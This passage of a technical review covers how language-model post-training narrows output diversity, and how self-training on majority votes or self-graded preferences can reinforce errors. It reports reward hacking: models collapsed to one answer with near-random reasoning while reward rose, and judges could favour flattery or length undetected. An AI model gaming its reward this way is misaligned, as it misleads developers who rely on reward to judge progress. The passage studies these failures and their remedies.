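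The method from Dierking and colleagues requires the developer to choose a target for how often each view should appear. It pulls the model's mix of views toward that target but leaves the choice of responses within each view unchanged. If ordinary training gives odds of 16 to 1 for A and the target is an even split, weighting the two equally gives odds of √16 to 1, or 4 to 1. In two preliminary tests, the method moved the mix of views on one value dimension closer to its target while raising the reward on another.

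### Equally good answers

Uncommon answers can disappear even when raters don't disagree. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favor familiar text, so a conventional joke beats an unusual one of the same quality. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct, and checked whether the response that a base model (one with no training after pretraining) found more likely also had a higher helpfulness rating. It tended to. They describe the effect as

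reward = true quality + α × log π₀(y|x)

and estimate α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. Substituting this into the ideal solution raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If one joke is twice as likely as an equally good one before training, it becomes about three times as likely when β is 1 and about 100 times as likely when β is 0.1. These figures are only illustrative, because the team estimated α from the average likelihood per token, not from that of whole responses. Raters may also have found the more typical responses clearer, which would be a real advantage.

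The most detailed measurements of lost variety come from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). At each stage of training Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the team collected 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. "Think" is the version trained to reason before it answers, and "Instruct" answers directly. The table shows changes as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

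| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Preference training clearly reduced Instruct's diversity, but supervised fine-tuning reduced diversity more in both versions. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when a 70-billion-parameter model continued poems. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after direct preference optimization.

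Earlier, Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made summaries of the same Reddit post much more alike in wording and meaning. They saw no meaningful difference in initial tests on general instructions, perhaps because their measures suit short texts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are instead more varied than their target data, and that further fine-tuning can correct either too little or too much variety.

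The loss of uncommon answers also gets the grade "shown directly," although preference training often accounts for less of it than the stage before.

### How much of the narrowing is wanted

Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much by repeating their measurements on correct responses only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all the missing variety had come from wrong programs. The share that remained was 57% to 64% on math problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

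A model can still perform worse when its correct answers become less varied. Developers sometimes sample many answers and take the most common one, which works better when the model can reach an answer in different ways. On algebra problems, two models were each right about 49% of the time. The one with twice the diversity among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7.

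Stories have no correct answer. A language-model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but 16 samples contained the equivalent of only 2.6 different stories, down from 6.9. This is an improvement for a user who wants one story. On contested topics from PRISM, Think lost 78% of its diversity, which is more worrying because it could mean that some viewpoints are missing, though the measure can't show whether any disappeared.

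### Getting the variety back by asking

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, each with its probability. They reason that a model that always tells the same joke will still write a varied list if asked for one. On the poem task, this restored diversity to about two thirds of the base model's level, compared with about a quarter for the ordinary prompt.

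On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes 1.83 with the ordinary prompt and 3.01 with the new one. Asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 2.93, so most of the increase came from asking for a list. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't solve the problem only by changing how a model is used. Their main evidence is that turning off Think's written reasoning did not restore its diversity. They didn't test asking for several answers, so their result doesn't contradict the recovery Zhang and colleagues measured. But that recovery was incomplete, and most users ask for only one answer, so they never see the others.

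Some training methods try to prevent the loss instead. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes versions of direct preference optimization that favor varied responses or let two similarly good responses count as a tie. Ties should especially help with typicality, since they remove the need to pick an arbitrary winner.

### Training on text from other models

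The large losses of diversity during supervised fine-tuning may come from the training text. Think was trained on about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. Instruct started from Think's first stage, then trained on a broader mix of sources and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity, though some of that recovery could be an effect of further training.

Repeating the process could do more damage. Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Shumailov and others (2024), in which rare content gradually disappeared as each generation of models trained on text generated by the last. Sampling alone can cause this. If an answer appears in one of every 1,000 texts, a random sample of 1,000 will miss it 37% of the time, and a new model trained only on that sample will have no example of it. Later researchers objected that developers usually keep the original text and add to it.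 In that case the rare answer stays in the data, though its share shrinks as generated text accumulates. For preference-trained models, this gradual loss belongs in the middle grade, "shown for a related method."

### Less common languages

*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) comes closest to testing skill in rare languages. It reports that reinforcement learning on math problems in various languages pushed models' written reasoning toward the language that dominated their pretraining. The drift was minimal for Chinese and Japanese, moderate for Korean, and "catastrophic" for Thai and Ukrainian. Harder problems made the drift worse, and one model that had been stable on grade-school problems switched languages after the researchers added more difficult ones.

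Switching languages seems to have helped the models earn their reward, since methods that kept the reasoning in the original language lost much of the accuracy gain. So the models didn't necessarily get worse at math, but a Thai student who wanted to follow the solution would still be worse off.

This training rewarded correct answers rather than human preferences, so the evidence gets only the middle grade. Preference training could have a similar effect if the reward model is less reliable in some languages, as Wu and Choudhury found with translated comparisons. For unfamiliar prompts in general, the evidence suggests the opposite. Kirk and colleagues tested models on multi-step instructions unlike those in training, and performance dropped much less after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning alone.

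## Errors that confirm themselves: language models trained on their own judgments

A standard reward model learns from human comparisons and then stays fixed. Some newer methods let the language model grade its own answers as it trains, without human comparisons or a fixed reward model. The method closest to pseudo-labeling works on questions with one right answer, such as math problems. The model answers each question many times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.

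### Rewarding agreement

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter math model, in this way. One round runs as follows:

1. Draw 16 math problems, without their answers.
2. Let the current model write 32 solutions to each problem, and extract the final answers.
3. Take the most common answer to each problem as its pseudo-label.
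4. Give a reward of 1 to every solution that reached this answer and 0 to the others.
5. Adjust the model's weights once, so that rewarded solutions become more likely and the others less likely. The next round starts from the adjusted model.

In the basic form of this training, the weight on each solution is its reward minus the average reward for the same problem. Suppose 20 of the 32 solutions give the answer 12 and the rest give 15. The average reward is 0.625, so each solution that gives 12 has a weight of +0.375 and each that gives 15 has a weight of −0.625. If 15 is correct, the update makes the correct solutions less likely, and 12 will probably win the next vote by a larger margin. The updates for this problem stop only when all 32 solutions give the same answer, even if it is wrong.

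As Shafayat and colleagues point out, a model could therefore earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every problem.

### Gains, then collapse

The team trained models on three sets of competition problems and tested them on other competitions. At their peak, the models were about twice as accurate as the starting model. With two of the training sets, they did about as well as models trained on the true answers. With the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates at about three quarters of what true answers produced, then fell sharply. Training on one of the easier sets also led to collapse when it continued for more than two passes through the data.

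The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought that training was going well. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. The tissue model that classified every patch as normal had collapsed in a similar way.

Shafayat and colleagues then had the starting model vote once on every problem and kept those labels fixed. Training remained stable and reached about the same accuracy as with refreshed labels. The tissue experiments could not isolate the effect of label timing, because Noisy Student and FixMatch also differed in other ways. Here the main change was when the model computed its labels, so the result is better evidence that refreshing them can cause a collapse.

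Training on easier problems also helped. The team used only the third of DAPO on which the starting model's votes agreed most, a selection that requires no true answers. Accuracy kept improving over three passes and reached about the level achieved by training on the full set with true answers.

### Which models and subjects collapse

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for a wrong label. The sample of solutions may be unlucky, or the model's most probable answer may be wrong. More votes correct only the first problem. With two possible answers and m votes, a model that is right with probability 0.5 + γ produces a wrong label with a probability of at most

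e^(−2mγ²)

If the model is right with probability 0.5 − γ, the same expression is an upper bound on its chance of producing a correct label. For a model that is right 30% of the time, γ is 0.2, so this chance is at most about 8% with 32 votes and 0.6% with 64.

In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 30 problems from AIME 2025, a difficult American high-school math competition. Nearly all its majority answers were wrong. The share of solutions that agreed with the majority approached 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. But accuracy had started at only 0.8%, so it could not have fallen much.

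The same model started with much higher accuracy on 1,351 math questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, so its accuracy could fall further. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training on those questions without their answers.

| Model | Before | Majority vote | Wang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.5 | 10.9 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.6 | 46.0 | 64.7 |
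| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.4 | 76.1 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 55.2 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.5 | Collapsed | 45.8 |

The smallest model ended near 10%, the score expected from guessing among ten options. The math-specialized model of the same size gained almost 11 points. Wang and colleagues scored the final version of each model instead of the best one, so a late collapse shows up in their results.

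Their own method updates more cautiously when the votes are divided. If a new vote contradicts a once-unanimous answer, the method trains on the earlier solutions instead. It can't identify a wrong majority, yet it avoided all the losses in the table. It also uses direct preference optimization rather than ordinary reinforcement learning, so the table doesn't show which change helped. On AIME 2025, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and Llama collapsed even with this method.

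Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared models across subjects, training on 1,024 problems and testing on separate benchmarks. When majority votes supplied the reward, only a math-specialized Qwen model improved, and it did so in both math and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved at first in science but collapsed after 500 updates. When the team instead rewarded the model's own certainty, a method related to entropy minimization, performance collapsed in every setting.

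These results are less favorable than those of Wang and colleagues, whose Llama model improved from 40.3% to 57.4% on one set of math problems. They trained and tested on the same problems, which may explain part of the difference.

Rahman and colleagues attribute success to earlier training in the subject. Llama-3.2-3B did learn from majority votes after the researchers trained it on 43,500 solutions with full reasoning. Training on the same problems without the reasoning was not enough. Additional pretraining on 52 billion tokens of math text increased the gain but did not replace the worked solutions.

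### Wrong votes that did no harm

A wrong majority doesn't always reinforce itself. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems, once with true answers and once with majority votes. They tested it on 134 hard problems, almost all absent from the training data. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of training on votes, 13 of those 66 majorities (about 20%) were correct, and only 3 of the 68 initially correct majorities had become wrong. Simply drawing new solutions from the same model corrected 4 of 55 wrong majorities (7%).

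The model did not train on votes for these test problems, so the improvement came from training on other problems. Each step combined the gradients from 256 problems. In separate measurements at batch sizes of 64 and above, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch, the majority vote was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

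Wilson and colleagues explain this by the way gradients add up. If B gradients have a typical length s and an average alignment ρ, their sum has a length of

s × √(B × (1 + (B − 1)ρ))

The alignment is roughly the average cosine of the angle between two gradients. It is 0 when they point in unrelated directions and 1 when they all point the same way. Suppose the correct gradients have length 1 and an alignment of 0.02, and wrong labels on 30% of the problems each add an error that also has length 1:

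| Problems | Wrong labels | Length of the correct sum | Errors with alignment 0 | Errors with alignment 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 77 | 40 | 9 | 14 |
| 2,560 | 770 | 365 | 28 | 112 |

As the batch grows, unrelated errors shrink from 22% to 8% of the correct sum, while errors that share a direction shrink only from 35% to 31%. An even larger batch would hardly reduce these shared errors further.

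At the start of training, correct gradients had an alignment of 0.022 on problems where the majority answer was correct and 0.007 where it was wrong. The errors from majority voting had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as a random reward.

To test whether this difference mattered, Wilson and colleagues corrupted the true labels of a smaller model's responses. They first flipped some labels at random. In a second test, they applied the same rule to every problem, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table shows the estimated cosine between the resulting update and the correct one. A value of 1 means the two updates have the same direction, though sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1. A negative value means that training would move the model away from correct answers.

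| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20% | 1.01 |
| Random flips | 31% | 1.04 |
| Flips by length | 10% | 0.77 |
| Flips by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

Random errors in the labels did not damage the update's direction, but the same number of errors ruined it when they followed a common rule. Wilson and colleagues conclude that a model's own labels can replace true answers when its errors are specific to single problems, but should fail when many problems share an error, such as a widespread misconception.

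Rahman and colleagues offer some independent support. They replaced true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, which usually differs from problem to problem. Qwen models kept their gains in math and science with up to 70% of the labels replaced. But Llama's performance declined once half the labels were wrong, so the result depends on the model as well as the pattern of errors.

Training on true answers still produced a better model. On 500 test problems, accuracy by majority vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on votes and to 84.5% after training on true answers. The gains in single-answer accuracy were much closer, at 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true answers. Training on votes mainly taught the model to give on its first try the answer it would otherwise have reached by voting.

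The runs also lasted only 26 steps, far fewer than the 400 to 600 updates after which Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy fall. Wilson and colleagues examined how errors accumulated over nine steps and found that they built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. So the two studies don't contradict each other. Wrong votes may mostly cancel out early in training, until the model starts giving the same answer to different problems, the most extreme form of shared error. Batch size could also contribute to the difference. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems per update, while Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared signal outweighs the problem-specific part only above 37 to 66 problems, depending on the model.

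### Shared errors in the imaging cases

Most of the imaging failures fit this criterion, because an unfamiliar stain or a teacher model that misses small organs can cause the same error in many images. Noisy Student and the Alzheimer's model are harder to explain, because both improved even though their pseudo-labels probably contained shared errors.

The mathematics allows for such exceptions, because a shared error has to be large relative to the correct signal to do much harm. In a very large batch, the ratio of error to signal approaches

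ε × (s_e / s_g) × √(ρ_e / ρ_g)

where ε is the share of wrong labels, s_e and ρ_e are the length and alignment of the errors, and s_g and ρ_g are those of the correct gradients. If the lengths and alignments are equal and 10% of the labels are wrong, the ratio is 0.1, which turns the update by only about 6 degrees.

This flexibility also makes it easy to fit the criterion to a result after the fact. None of the imaging studies measured these quantities. Researchers could measure them on the labeled test patches from hospital 5 by comparing the gradients from FixMatch's pseudo-labels with those from the true labels.

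### Judges trained on their own preferences

The collapses in this section all happened on questions with right answers, and researchers could detect them using answer keys withheld from the model. Preferences have no such key, so if a model comes to prefer flattering responses and its judgments are always consistent, nothing in those judgments will reveal the problem.

Preferences may also be more prone to shared errors, since a reward model that favors long or agreeable responses does so on many prompts. Wilson and colleagues tested one reward model on their math problems. Its errors had an alignment of 0.054, compared with 0.0003 for majority voting on the same responses. But the resulting update had a cosine of 0.98 with the correct one, an angle of about 11 degrees, so shared errors did little harm at the start of training.

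Yuan and others introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. One model writes several responses to each prompt, scores them itself and trains on pairs of high- and low-scoring responses. The updated model then writes and scores the next set. The labels stay fixed within a round, but each new judge has been trained on the previous judge's scores. Over three rounds, the model's judgments agreed slightly more often with human rankings. Its responses also more than doubled in length, which could mean that a preference for length was reinforcing itself.

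Human labels may help to limit such errors. Of the semi-supervised reward models that He and colleagues trained, PairRM was the only one that learned from pseudo-labels alone and the only one that lost much accuracy on Chat Hard. But it also differed from the others in design and data.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, tried to stop such errors from building up by averaging a judge's past and present decisions. The judge is a language model that reads two responses, writes a critique and picks one. For each pair, the method works as follows:

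1. The judge compares the responses eight times. A vote for the first response counts as −1 and a vote for the second as +1.
2. The method averages these votes, and separately averages the pseudo-labels that the pair received earlier in training, beginning with one from the untrained judge.
3. It adds the two averages. A negative sum makes the first response the preferred one, a positive sum the second, and a sum of zero gives no label.
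4. Judgments that match the label earn a reward of 1, and those that don't earn −1. Matching judgments get another 0.1 if their critiques closely resemble the others.

If five of the eight votes favor the first response, the current average is −0.25. If three of four earlier labels favored the second, the past average is +0.5. The sum is +0.25, so the second response keeps the label despite losing the latest vote.

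The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of an 8-billion-parameter judge. RMB is one of the five benchmarks and covers helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 kinds of task.

| Training | Average of five benchmarks | RMB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 78.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with human labels | 72.5 | 78.2 |
| Majority vote | 71.7 | 74.2 |
| ConsistRM | 73.5 | 79.1 |
| ConsistRM without past labels | 70.4 | 74.2 |

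Majority voting raised the average score but lowered the RMB score by 4.6 points. Liang and colleagues attribute its weak results to growing bias in the pseudo-labels late in training. ConsistRM avoided the drop on RMB, but without the past labels its average fell below that of the untrained judge. ConsistRM's one-point lead over human labels is less certain, because it is small for such benchmarks.

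A judge could also agree with itself perfectly by always choosing the first response, just as a model could by giving every math problem the same answer. Developers can detect this without human labels by swapping the order of the two responses. Liang and colleagues counted a judgment as correct only if it was right in both orders. On two benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 59.9% before training, 61.3% after training on human labels and 65.2% with ConsistRM.

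Although the paper describes the method as free of human annotation, the team used human labels to remove pairs that the untrained judge got right all eight times. Averaging also can't correct a bias the judge had before training. If the untrained judge favors long responses, its early labels will too, and the average will preserve that bias.

### Frozen labels, outside checks and fresh human judgments

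Frozen labels prevented the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed, but they may slow learning. Wilson and colleagues relabeled the responses from step 20 using the starting model's votes. These votes were nearly as accurate as the current model's, with a correct majority on 33% of problems rather than 35%. But they produced only 63% of the useful update, compared with 98% for current votes, and the update was about 25 degrees off course rather than 14. A developer may have to choose between faster learning and protection against a later collapse. ConsistRM compromises by mixing old and new labels.

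Evidence from outside the model can correct a wrong majority, which freezing the labels cannot do. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) had a second language model turn each math solution into a short Python program. If the program's result matched the solution's answer, that solution counted as five votes instead of one. Suppose ten solutions give a wrong answer and six give the right one, and the programs confirm one of the wrong solutions and four of the right ones. The wrong answer then has 14 votes and the right one has 22.

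Giving extra votes to solutions that a checking model confirmed raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.8% to 20.8%, and it beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every unconfirmed solution worked less well, because the checks were right only about 73% of the time. A very weak checking model made the labels less stable than plain voting did.

The benefit was larger on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie. The starting model solved 52.1% of them. Training on majority votes lowered this to 48.6%, while training with checks by a logic solver raised it to 78.5%. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence. But a program can check only parts of most responses that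 people compare, such as a calculation or a word limit.

For everything else, the independent evidence has to come from people. Shafayat and colleagues found that true answers to 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems, were enough to stop training near peak performance. A developer could do the equivalent for preferences by regularly having people compare the current model's responses and checking whether the judge agrees. With 500 comparisons and 75% agreement, the standard error is about two points, so the developer would notice a drop of ten points. The comparisons could also be used to retrain the judge, which slows reward over-optimization. They would not reveal an error that the people share, such as a liking for flattery.

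Self-confirming errors get the middle grade, "shown for a related method." Language models have collapsed after training on their own votes, but on questions with right answers. The drop on RMB comes from a setting closer to preference training, but Liang and colleagues measured it in the judge and did not use that judge to train another model. The self-rewarding model did train on its own preferences, and it improved over three rounds. The prediction that a model trained this way for longer would collapse completely still rests only on analogy.
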